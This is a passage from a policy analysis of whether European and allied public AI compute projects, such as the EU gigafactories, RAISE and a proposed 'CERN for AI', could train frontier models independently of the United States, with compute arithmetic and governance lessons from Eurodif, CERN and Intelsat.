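**No country can do it alone.** Compute is clearly concentrated in the US. The Blueprint's chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100 equivalents there and only 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined. The claim that no other country could afford to act alone is weaker. A rich country could afford the projected $20.6 billion cluster, and the Blueprint says a continuous programme would be unaffordable but doesn't estimate its cost. Leicht estimates about $500 billion, but he also notes that Germany has taken on debt packages of a similar size. The obstacle for the largest middle powers may therefore be political willingness, although most countries could not raise anything close to that amount.

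The June order confirmed that dependence on American models is risky. Leicht prefers to make the dependence mutual by attracting American investment and supplying things that American companies need. This might deter a government that cares about economic losses, but it would be much less reliable after a capture. Leicht also doubts that such incentives constrain the current administration.

The partnership wouldn't end its members' dependence either, because it would still need American GPUs. Members would depend on imported chips instead of imported models, but losing access to chips would hurt them more slowly.

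One weakness of the Blueprint's argument is that countries can use American models and keep a less capable fallback for essential services, so they don't have to choose between adopting foreign AI everywhere and avoiding it. The argument is stronger if frontier models accelerate AI research, because the gap between the best models and everyone else's could then grow very quickly.

**Open-weight models and followers.** Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by more than six months in their comparison of strategies, but by three months for some models in a later passage. They expect the gap to grow as governments stop developers from publishing dangerous models. They also point out that licences can restrict use, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military purposes. These are good reasons not to count on future releases, but weaker reasons against keeping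 copies of models already available.

Leicht has a different objection to aiming for second place. If the US locks the best models away, other developers won't be able to study them or train on their answers, and a second-best model may not be good enough for defence. If the US keeps selling access, Leicht argues, a model somewhat behind the frontier could be useful, but importing US models is cheaper than building one.

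That leaves out a temporary cut-off, during which a follower's model could keep essential services running. But a country might get much of that protection by keeping a stock of downloaded models, without training its own.

The Blueprint counted on five EU gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 chips by 2027, to help give the partners enough resources. The first ones are now unlikely to open before late 2028, and the public will get at most about a third of their capacity. Pooling the public share would therefore give the partnership much less computing capacity than the Blueprint assumed. Whether that would be enough to train a frontier model needs a separate calculation.

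The claim about talent is also optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from or worked in a country other than the US or China. That number includes people who left Europe decades ago and have no plans to return. Citations also measure influence on research, not the ability to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one model. Still, a partnership wouldn't need most of the 87. Leicht's plan calls for about seven exceptional founders and some 150 senior researchers, many of whom would bring techniques they had learned at American companies.

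Data is probably the smallest obstacle. Most of it is public, and members could share the cost of the expert-written examples that are not.

Abecassis and colleagues and Petropoulos and colleagues both hope that clever research will make up for a shortage of chips, and they point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that came close to the frontier with comparatively few resources. Leicht replies that the low training costs people quote for such models leave out the experiments and AI agents that developers now depend on. He also expects a developer with abundant compute to be more likely to find a new method. Leicht's arguments don't rule out a breakthrough at a smaller laboratory, but an emergency plan that relied on one would be weak.

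The fixed-cost argument holds despite these objections. If five countries want to train the same kind of model, sharing one $20 billion cluster costs each of them $4 billion, and the resulting model will be better than any that five separate $4 billion projects would produce. The Blueprint is less convincing about why each country needs a frontier model. A country probably doesn't need one to withstand a cut-off of a few months, but the case for joint training is much stronger if members want protection against a capture that lasts for years.

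### Moving faster than CERN did

A joint laboratory would also have to start quickly. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* notes that CERN's twelve founding countries took almost four and a half years to get from a speech in December 1949 to a fully ratified convention. At the Blueprint's growth rate, the cost of a leading training run would rise about fiftyfold in that time. An EU joint undertaking could avoid a new treaty, though Britain, Switzerland and Canada would still have to negotiate their membership.

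CERN also had help from the US. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed the 1950 UNESCO resolution that got the project moving. Seifert thinks the US wanted to tie West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, although he describes his account as a patchwork of inferences. Whatever its motives were then, the US would have less reason to support an AI laboratory designed to reduce its influence.

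In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier concludes from this unusual history that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. Particle physics was also easier to share, because its discoveries don't give a country an obvious military advantage. Governments may be much less willing to share a model that can find weaknesses in each other's computer systems.

### Projects that would concentrate AI further

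Some proposals would avoid a conflict with the US government by putting it in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The allies would include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. China would not take part, because Belfield thinks the military uses of AI and the risk of espionage make a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable.

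Belfield models his proposal on the US-led F-35 fighter jet programme, which partners join at three levels according to what they pay. Their level affects which technology they receive, which contracts they can compete for and how soon they get their aircraft. An AI version would begin with a pilot project and grow until it could carry out a training run of about 10²⁹ operations. Belfield expects the investment to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Members would share access to the resulting AI models and other benefits.

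Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, but some of the reasoning is persuasive. For example, an American president might find it harder to misuse a system if officials from several other democracies helped to run it.

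The partnership would still leave the allies with little to fall back on if the US cut them off. The US would lead it, and other frontier projects would eventually merge into it. Belfield also proposes a related agreement under which countries without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. If a group captured the US government despite the allies' involvement, it would control the leading member of the only major frontier project, and the allies might have no comparable project elsewhere.

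Brundage, the former head of policy research at OpenAI, goes further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* and proposes merging frontier AI efforts into one highly secure, safe and transparent civilian project. Brundage acknowledges that nobody has developed the idea into a detailed plan and that it is far from ready for governments to adopt.

A single project would remove the pressure to release a model before a competitor does, and it could apply the same safety rules to all frontier training. That is a serious benefit for anyone mainly worried about accidents or a careless race. But it would not serve as a reserve, because there would be no second frontier laboratory to fall back on.

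### What the EU has built under the name

Von der Leyen returned to the comparison in February 2025, when she launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reported a mixed response. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, advised the EU to make better use of EuroHPC JU "instead of reinventing the wheel". Using EuroHPC JU would be quicker than creating a new institution, but its machines serve many users and are spread across many sites.

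The geography also fits the name poorly. According to Swissinfo, CERN's founders chose Switzerland because it was neutral and internationally accessible, yet it risked exclusion from the gigafactories.

The Commission's other project is the Resource for Artificial Intelligence Science in Europe (RAISE), which it launched as a pilot in November 2025. Semafor's *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* reports that RAISE has €107 million from Horizon Europe. It is a digital hub where researchers can find compute, data, funding and colleagues, and it emphasizes subjects such as cancer treatment and disaster forecasting.

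RAISE's budget is about a third of one per cent of the budget in the Centre for Future Generations' plan. If RAISE spent it all on superchips at that plan's price, it could buy about 1,650, with nothing left for electricity or staff. The budget may be sensible for a scientific network, but RAISE isn't a laboratory for training frontier models and could do little to replace foreign AI after a cut-off.

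Reddel and Pataki had warned against this narrower approach in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. They wanted Europe to develop advanced general-purpose AI, and criticised earlier proposals for concentrating on using AI in science. After the Commission chose a science network anyway, the Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* urged it to add a central research site, concentrated compute and its own teams working on general-purpose models.

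Academic supporters of a CERN for AI were blunter. *The European Commission is playing with words*, in Science|Business, lists the features of CERN that the CLAIRE confederation, now called Cairne, considers essential. An international treaty protects CERN's independence and long-term budget. All its funding is public, and each member country sends both a scientist and a political representative to its governing body.

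The gigafactories, which private consortia will own, don't meet that description. RAISE is closer, since it is public and serves science, but it lacks CERN's treaty and shared central laboratory. In February 2026, two long-standing advocates of the idea, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, again called for a single pan-European centre with long-term public funding. In a viewpoint summarised in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they warned against diluting the CERN model or repackaging other projects under its name.

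## Whether public compute could train a frontier model

Public compute projects range from JUPITER, which already has 24,000 chips, to Leicht's proposal for 3 million faster ones, which nobody has agreed to buy. A rough calculation suggests that Europe's best public machine could handle a training run a few times larger than GPT-4's, and that only proposals costing tens or hundreds of billions would come near the current frontier.

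### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run depends on four things:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

JUPITER's chips are each about as fast as an H100. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H100's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. Chips never reach their peak for long, because they have to wait for data and for each other. If JUPITER achieved 40 per cent of it for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the sum would be:

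24,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. JUPITER could repeat that run in less than a month.

A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, or roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The Centre for Future Generations' plan relies on that ratio, and a comparison with Huawei's chips by SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, implies nearly the same speed. In 90 days, 100,000 Blackwells could do about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and Leicht's 3 million could do about 2 × 10²⁸.

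A real gigafactory might be much smaller than 100,000 Blackwells. The EU's call sets its minimum in H100 equivalents, so a consortium could qualify as a large facility with only 40,000 Blackwell chips. The table uses H100 equivalents and compares each result with the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and is the largest whose size is known.

| Machine | H100 equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
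|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 0.15 |
| Large gigafactory, first-phase minimum | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.25 |
| Large gigafactory, second-phase minimum | 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips | 250,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| Leicht's 3 million Blackwell chips | 7,500,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 46 |

The 40 per cent is a little generous. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training, and the published figures for the Swiss model Apertus work out at about 32 per cent. But some developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster, and for the one model in their sample that did this, Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50 per cent higher. Neither adjustment would change a machine's position in the table very much.

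### The frontier in late 2026

The largest training runs have probably grown a lot since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. JUPITER would need 20 months just to match Grok 4's training compute, and on the same trend the compute used in the largest runs would grow about fifteenfold in that time.

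The largest American sites are big enough for such runs. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first, with 1.11 million H100 equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million. JUPITER has about 2 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, and a large gigafactory built to its minimum size would have 9 per cent.

According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 had 100,000 H100 equivalents, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. A large gigafactory that reached its minimum size in 2029 would match the 2024 record nearly five years later. Epoch expects one Meta site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028.

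### Why one run is not enough

Before the final training run, researchers try out ideas on smaller models, generate training data, and train models that they never release. In the Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that a developer wants to know its methods work before it commits months of computing to them. The article gives Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens otherwise. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

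Denain and Wu estimated how much the rest of this work costs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the formula above in reverse to convert the estimated operations behind each company's released models into hours of chip time, which they priced at $1.50 to $3.00 each. (At those prices, the 90-day run on JUPITER would cost between $78 million and $156 million.) The final runs came to 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 per cent, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

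These shares come from only three companies, and they measure spending, not operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of operations is probably lower. Still, they would greatly reduce the compute a public machine had left for a final run. Suppose a laboratory had a large gigafactory of minimum size to itself for a year. If it divided its chip time as OpenAI divided its money, it would have about 35 days for the final run, enough for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. MiniMax's split would allow 82 days and 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is still less than Grok 4 took.

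The 90-day estimates look even more optimistic once reinforcement learning is included. The chips spend most of this stage generating the model's attempts at problems, which uses them much less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume they run at only 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed. If half the operations in a 90-day run were reinforcement learning at 10 per cent of peak speed, the run would take 225 days.

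Frontier developers also use a growing amount of compute to run AI agents that do research. Leicht points out that a new public laboratory would have no strong agents of its own and would have to rent them from competitors. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. A cut-off would end any access the laboratory had bought.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research and training. That half alone is more than the EU's seven gigafactories would have in total if each were built at its minimum size, and most of the gigafactories' time will go to paying customers. Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, though all these estimates are rough.

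### Who has the world's compute

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of world AI compute at 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. These shares are approximate and now over a year old. The chart in their paper adds up to only about 1.4 million H100 equivalents in the US, China and the rest of the G7, because it leaves out clusters that aren't in a public database. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 12 million in use at the end of 2025, even if chips took six months to go from the factory into service.

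The broad pattern has lasted, however. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index from CNAS, an American think tank, for the claim that two countries control about 90 per cent. American companies look even stronger when compute is counted by owner instead of location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This tally would count a Microsoft data centre in Ireland as American rather than European, and ownership is a better guide than location to who could switch it off.

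Seven gigafactories with a combined 600,000 H100 equivalents would have had 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, which would cut that share to about 2 per cent by the end of 2026, before anyone has started building the gigafactories. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the chips it makes for Google.

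The gap in spending is just as wide. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest American cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, more than double the roughly $300 billion that Abecassis and colleagues reported for 2025. Some of this pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep rather than new chips. The EU hopes its gigafactories will attract a little over €30 billion in total, over several years. Anthropic, which is smaller than any of the cloud companies, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the EU's €30 billion in less than a year.

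### A target that keeps moving

Abecassis and colleagues project costs by multiplying the price of a leading training run by 2.4 each year, its average growth from 2016 to 2024, and the price of a leading cluster by 1.9. If training prices grow at that rate, a fixed budget that can pay for one leading run now would pay for less than half of one after a year, and about a fourteenth after three years.

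Even these projections now look too low. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. Chips and networking make up nearly three-quarters of the equipment and construction budget in the Centre for Future Generations' plan. If the proportion is similar at New Carlisle, its hardware has already cost about $26 billion, more than the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues expected the leading cluster to cost in 2028. One site can contain several clusters, so the comparison is rough. Their paper also lists much higher forecasts by others, including Anthropic's chief executive, who expected individual training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

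Public construction has gone more slowly than they assumed. They expected five gigafactories by 2027, which with 100,000 Blackwells each would have had a total of about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, a little more than Colossus 2 has now. As of December 2026, EuroHPC JU is still accepting bids, and the first-phase minimums for all seven facilities add up to only 220,000 H100 equivalents.

AI may be speeding up the leading developers' progress. In an assessment of Anthropic as of October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found that research and development there had accelerated. If a leading developer's progress became twice as fast, a public laboratory that took two years to reach today's frontier would then be behind that developer by four years of progress at the old rate.

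### Joining distant sites

Governments might try to make up for small machines by connecting them, but the chips normally have to share their adjustments to the weights after every training step. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, each site sends the other 16 trillion bits per step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits a second. If the calculations for each step take 20 seconds and the chips then wait for the exchange, they lose about 7 per cent of their time. With a link 25 times slower, the exchange takes 40 seconds and they lose two-thirds of their time.

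Distance matters much less than link capacity, since a signal in optical fibre travels 1,000 km in about five milliseconds. Engineers can reduce the traffic between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for about a hundred steps before averaging the copies. This cuts the traffic about a hundredfold, but the copies diverge between averaging rounds, so the model may learn a little less from each step.

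In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The chips were busy about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent when all of them were in the United States. That loss is fairly small, but a frontier run would need thousands of times as many chips and a far larger model. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that a Chinese research network linking 40 cities reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre, but Introl sells data-centre services and its blog is weak evidence for the figure.

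The main problem is probably the shortage of public computing power rather than the speed lost by linking machines. If JUPITER joined the largest public machines in Britain, Japan and Switzerland, they would have about 46,000 H100-class chips between them and be only 4 per cent as powerful as Colossus 2. At Prime Intellect's 83 per cent, they could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a quarter of what Grok 4 took. Every climate simulation and chemistry project on those machines would have to stop for those three months.

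Linking the gigafactories would be more useful. At their full minimum size and with the same loss, all seven together could do about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, three times as many as it took to train Grok 4. But the public will be able to use at most about a third of their time, which is just enough to train one model on the scale of Grok 4, at least three and a half years after xAI trained the original.

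### What Chinese developers have done with less

Chinese companies are the best evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier with less compute. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of British and American government tests that compared its skill at cyberattacks with that of the best closed models. One test required 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. In another test, on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 flaws on average.

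The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than their scores indicate. Kimi K3 was still clearly behind them, but it could sometimes take over a weakly defended network by itself, which would have been remarkable a year or two earlier. Its developer also has far fewer resources than OpenAI.

Over the periods that Denain and Wu studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those chips were about as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, the cluster was equivalent to roughly 40,000 H100s. A large gigafactory will have that many in its first phase,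 so size alone wouldn't stop a European laboratory from training a model like Meituan's.

Part of the savings came from learning from American models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, and says that DeepSeek and Moonshot did the same on a smaller scale. A follower can also save money in less disputed ways, by reading published research, studying how a leading model behaves, or learning that something is possible before spending anything on it.

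Denain and Wu's figures give a rough idea of how much this might be worth. A company that puts 9.6 per cent of its research compute budget into final runs spends about $10 in total for every dollar of final training, compared with about $4.40 at 22.6 per cent. If following the leaders explains the whole difference between OpenAI and MiniMax, then being unable to follow them would more than double the cost of each new model. That assumption is doubtful, because Z.ai was also behind the frontier and had a share close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are left out of the final runs, although that calculation somewhat understates the share.

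A cut-off would therefore hurt a public laboratory that planned to copy the Chinese approach, because the laboratory could no longer query the newest American models. It could still use the answers it had already collected, and it could learn from Kimi K3 or start from its weights. This would probably work well for the first model. Later models would depend on whether Chinese developers kept publishing, and some of those developers have been learning from American models.

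Chinese hardware is a less promising way round an American embargo. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents. It is about the size of a medium gigafactory and cost about $6.4 billion. It needs roughly two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. Trade data analysed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* are consistent with the smuggling of about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

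Huawei wouldn't have many chips to spare for Europe anyway. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits its output, because this memory supplies data fast enough to keep the chip working. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China can make for it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Power and people

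A lack of electricity probably doesn't keep public machines small. A large gigafactory needs capacity for 150 megawatts, while New Carlisle's computing equipment can already draw about 1,040 megawatts. Leicht's 5 to 6 gigawatts would be a very big project, but he would divide it among countries with spare power, such as Australia, France and the Scandinavian countries. He also points out that Germany built terminals for imported gas within ten months after Russian supplies fell in 2022.

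Private companies are already building on this scale in Europe. Microsoft will be the customer for a data centre at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, which Epoch AI expects to have 470,000 H100 equivalents by September 2027. That is nearly five times the minimum for a large gigafactory, and the first gigafactory will probably open more than a year later.

Talent is harder to buy than power. Meta has about as much compute as Anthropic, and Abecassis and colleagues think it has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it has too few leading researchers. SpaceXAI owns the world's most powerful AI data centre but still rents compute to Anthropic. Leicht puts the price at $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus cluster. A government that built an equally large data centre could also end up renting it out.

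Leicht describes hiring researchers from American laboratories as a fairly legal form of industrial espionage. He expects this to get harder because the companies increasingly keep their teams' work separate and leave more of it to AI agents. He may be right, but experienced researchers will still know which kinds of experiment usually fail, which would save a new laboratory a lot of chip time.

### How each programme measures up

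JUPITER could train a useful model from scratch today, with more compute than GPT-4 had and much better methods than were available then. It couldn't train a frontier model, and neither could the other national research machines. Canada's planned supercomputer would be of a similar size. At the Centre for Future Generations' prices, its whole budget of C$890 million would buy and house only about 22,000 H100 equivalents, with nothing left for electricity or staff. Chips will be cheaper by 2031, but frontier models will also need more compute. Britain's expanded research resource should reach about 110,000 H100 equivalents by 2030, enough to supply two-thirds of Grok 4's training compute in 90 days if the machines could all work together. India has plenty of chips, but they are spread across many companies, and most couldn't be used together to train one model.

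A large gigafactory of minimum size could match Grok 4's training run in about five months if it ran nothing else. Using only the public's third of the machine, the run would take 14 months. Either run would finish in 2029 or later and produce a model that is strong by 2025 standards. A consortium could build well above the minimum. A gigafactory with several hundred thousand H100 equivalents would be much better suited to large training runs, but it would still be much smaller than the sites that American companies plan to finish by early 2028.

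The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would depend mainly on the same machines, so it couldn't reach the frontier either unless its members bought far more chips than planned. The laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would come much closer. With a million H100 equivalents, it would be nearly as large as Colossus 2, and it wouldn't have hundreds of millions of users to serve. If governments had ordered the chips when the plan appeared in 2024, the laboratory might have trained a frontier model in 2026. If they ordered the same number now, they could probably build a good follower, but it would fall further behind each year without new money.

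The largest machine outside the United States may be in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, enough for a training run of 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. But the model would be OpenAI's, and American companies would operate the site.

Leicht's proposal is the only one for a laboratory outside American control that includes enough chips to stay at the frontier. Its 7.5 million H100 equivalents are about what OpenAI would have at the end of 2026 if its compute quadrupled for a third year in a row. The coalition would also need researchers who know how to use the chips, a source of AI agents, and four years of chip deliveries, which Washington could stop. If Washington stopped them halfway through, the coalition would have 1.5 million Blackwells, with slightly more computing power than the largest single site expected in January 2028. The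 laboratory might then train one or two competitive models before the chips wore out.

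## How a shared facility could be taken over from within

Any joint laboratory that came near the frontier would have hundreds of thousands of chips on some country's territory and a director in charge of them. The host state could seize the site or block its output. One member could collect enough votes to run the laboratory by itself. An outside power could bribe or threaten a single member. The laboratory's own leaders could also stop answering to the governments that appointed them.

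Nobody has built such a laboratory, so the best evidence comes from three older joint projects: a uranium plant in France, a satellite network led by the United States, and CERN.

### Seizure by the host state

A host government can send police to a data centre, cut off its electricity or take over its machines under emergency law. It can also forbid the staff to send the finished model abroad, which looks much less dramatic but has a similar effect on the partners.

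Iran's investment in Eurodif shows that a country can own a share of a foreign plant and still receive none of its output. Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain founded Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium in France for its owners' nuclear power stations. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which would have entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. In Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009), a spokeswoman for Areva, the plant's main owner, said Iran had never received "a single gram" of enriched uranium from France.

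After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government itself cancelled the fuel agreement with France and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. The companies involved wanted compensation, and in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (1980) they tried to secure it from the loan repayments due to Iran. The dispute was not settled until 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion for its loan and the interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium, but France refused to deliver it, arguing that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was also already under Western sanctions.

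Iran still owned 40 per cent of a company that held 25 per cent of Eurodif, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. France was also blocking Iran's dividends under a UN sanctions resolution. Iran's own decisions partly caused this, but its stake gave it very little once relations had broken down. Eurodif operated under French law alone, whereas Urenco, a similar company, was backed by an agreement between Germany, the Netherlands and Britain.

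Partners in a shared AI facility would have one big advantage over Iran, because a country needs to receive a model's weights only once, whereas a power station needs new fuel regularly. If the facility were taken over, a partner that already had a copy of the weights would lose only its share of the joint machines and access to any later models. Legal action would probably take too long to help with either, since a dispute as long as Iran's would outlast two generations of chips.

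CERN has much better legal protection than Eurodif. Its convention, reprinted in Uradni list's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske organizacije za jedrske raziskave* (2025), makes it an international organisation. A country that hosts one of its laboratories must sign an agreement with CERN covering its privileges and immunities and relations between the two. Switzerland's agreement dates from 1955 and France's from 1965 (Overheid.nl, 2007). CERN's premises are inviolable, so the host's officials normally need CERN's consent to enter. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

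CERN's site lies partly in France and partly in Switzerland. Under a French-Swiss convention cited in the United Nations Treaty Series, each host may intervene on the other's part of the site in certain circumstances. The Swiss Confederation's *Host State Act* (2007) also allows the government to revoke the immunities of organisations it hosts, or rescind its agreements with them, if it finds abuse. This rule is sensible for a law-abiding state, but a captured government could exploit it by falsely claiming abuse.

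CERN also has little that a government would want to seize. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A frontier model would be far more tempting. Legal immunity would therefore help a shared facility in an ordinary dispute with its host, but would help much less once the facility had been captured.

Spreading the machines across several countries gives more practical protection. If a laboratory keeps 100,000 accelerators in one country, the host can take all of them. If it splits them equally among four countries, each host could take only 25,000. The other three sites could continue inference and smaller training runs, provided they already had the weights, code and passwords.

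### Control through votes

A member could also take over without breaking any rules. Suppose a laboratory has four members whose votes match their financial contributions, with shares of 45, 20, 20 and 15 per cent. How much control each member has depends a great deal on the voting rule.

| Rule | What the largest member needs in order to win | Whether the other three can win without it |
|---|---|---|
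| Simple majority | Any one partner | Yes, with 55% |
| Two-thirds majority | Any two partners | No, because 55% is too little |
| Two-thirds majority, with each vote capped at 30% and the excess shared out | Any two partners | Yes, with 70% |

Under a simple majority, the largest member could win a vote by offering the smallest member a new data centre. The two-thirds rule prevents this, because the two together hold only 65% of the votes. But the rule also lets the largest member block any decision, so it could protect a director it liked or stop the others from receiving the weights.

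The cap removes this veto. The largest member keeps 30 votes, and its other 15 go equally to its three partners, who then have 25, 25 and 20. Any three members can now pass a decision, and any two can block one. With four members, this gives the same result as CERN's rule of one vote per country.

Whether a cap removes the largest member's veto depends on its level and on what happens to the excess votes. If the laboratory simply cancelled the extra 15 votes, 85 would remain, and a two-thirds majority would require 57. The other three members would have 55, so the largest could still block them. A cap of 40 per cent would also leave it with a veto, even if the others received the excess.

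Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with one member holding most of the votes. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists the quotas that determined each member's votes. The American member had 61 per cent, and Britain came next with 8.4 per cent. The US could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, provided enough other members attended. An American company, Comsat, also managed the system.

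America's allies had some protection. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes in addition to those of the US, the largest member. For some of these decisions, the threshold fell to 8.5 extra votes if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the US could then go ahead with their support even if every European member objected. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that in practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

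The European countries accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the members had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement. That agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended Comsat's control of the system after a transition. The other governors on the board shared the votes above the cap equally (INTELSAT, 1971). A substantive decision normally needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 per cent could have blocked it. But the board could also pass a decision if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so a big investor could keep a large vote without having a veto.

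Intelsat is an encouraging case because the US, its dominant member, gave up its majority. But that took nine years, and by then the US had secured the type of satellite it wanted. In AI, a member that controlled the best models for nine years might use them to increase its lead, which would give it much less reason to renegotiate. Intelsat's temporary rules were to stay in force until permanent ones replaced them, so a member that liked the temporary rules could benefit from delay. An AI laboratory would be safer if the largest member's extra votes expired on a fixed date, even if negotiations failed.

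Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The US and eight allies would found the project, and the US would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Releasing a model's weights, deploying it or deciding its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The US would need the support of at least five allies for these decisions, but the allies could never outvote it. The project might not get permanent rules until five years after it had built AGI, by which time the members would have made many of the most important decisions.

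### Buying off or threatening a member

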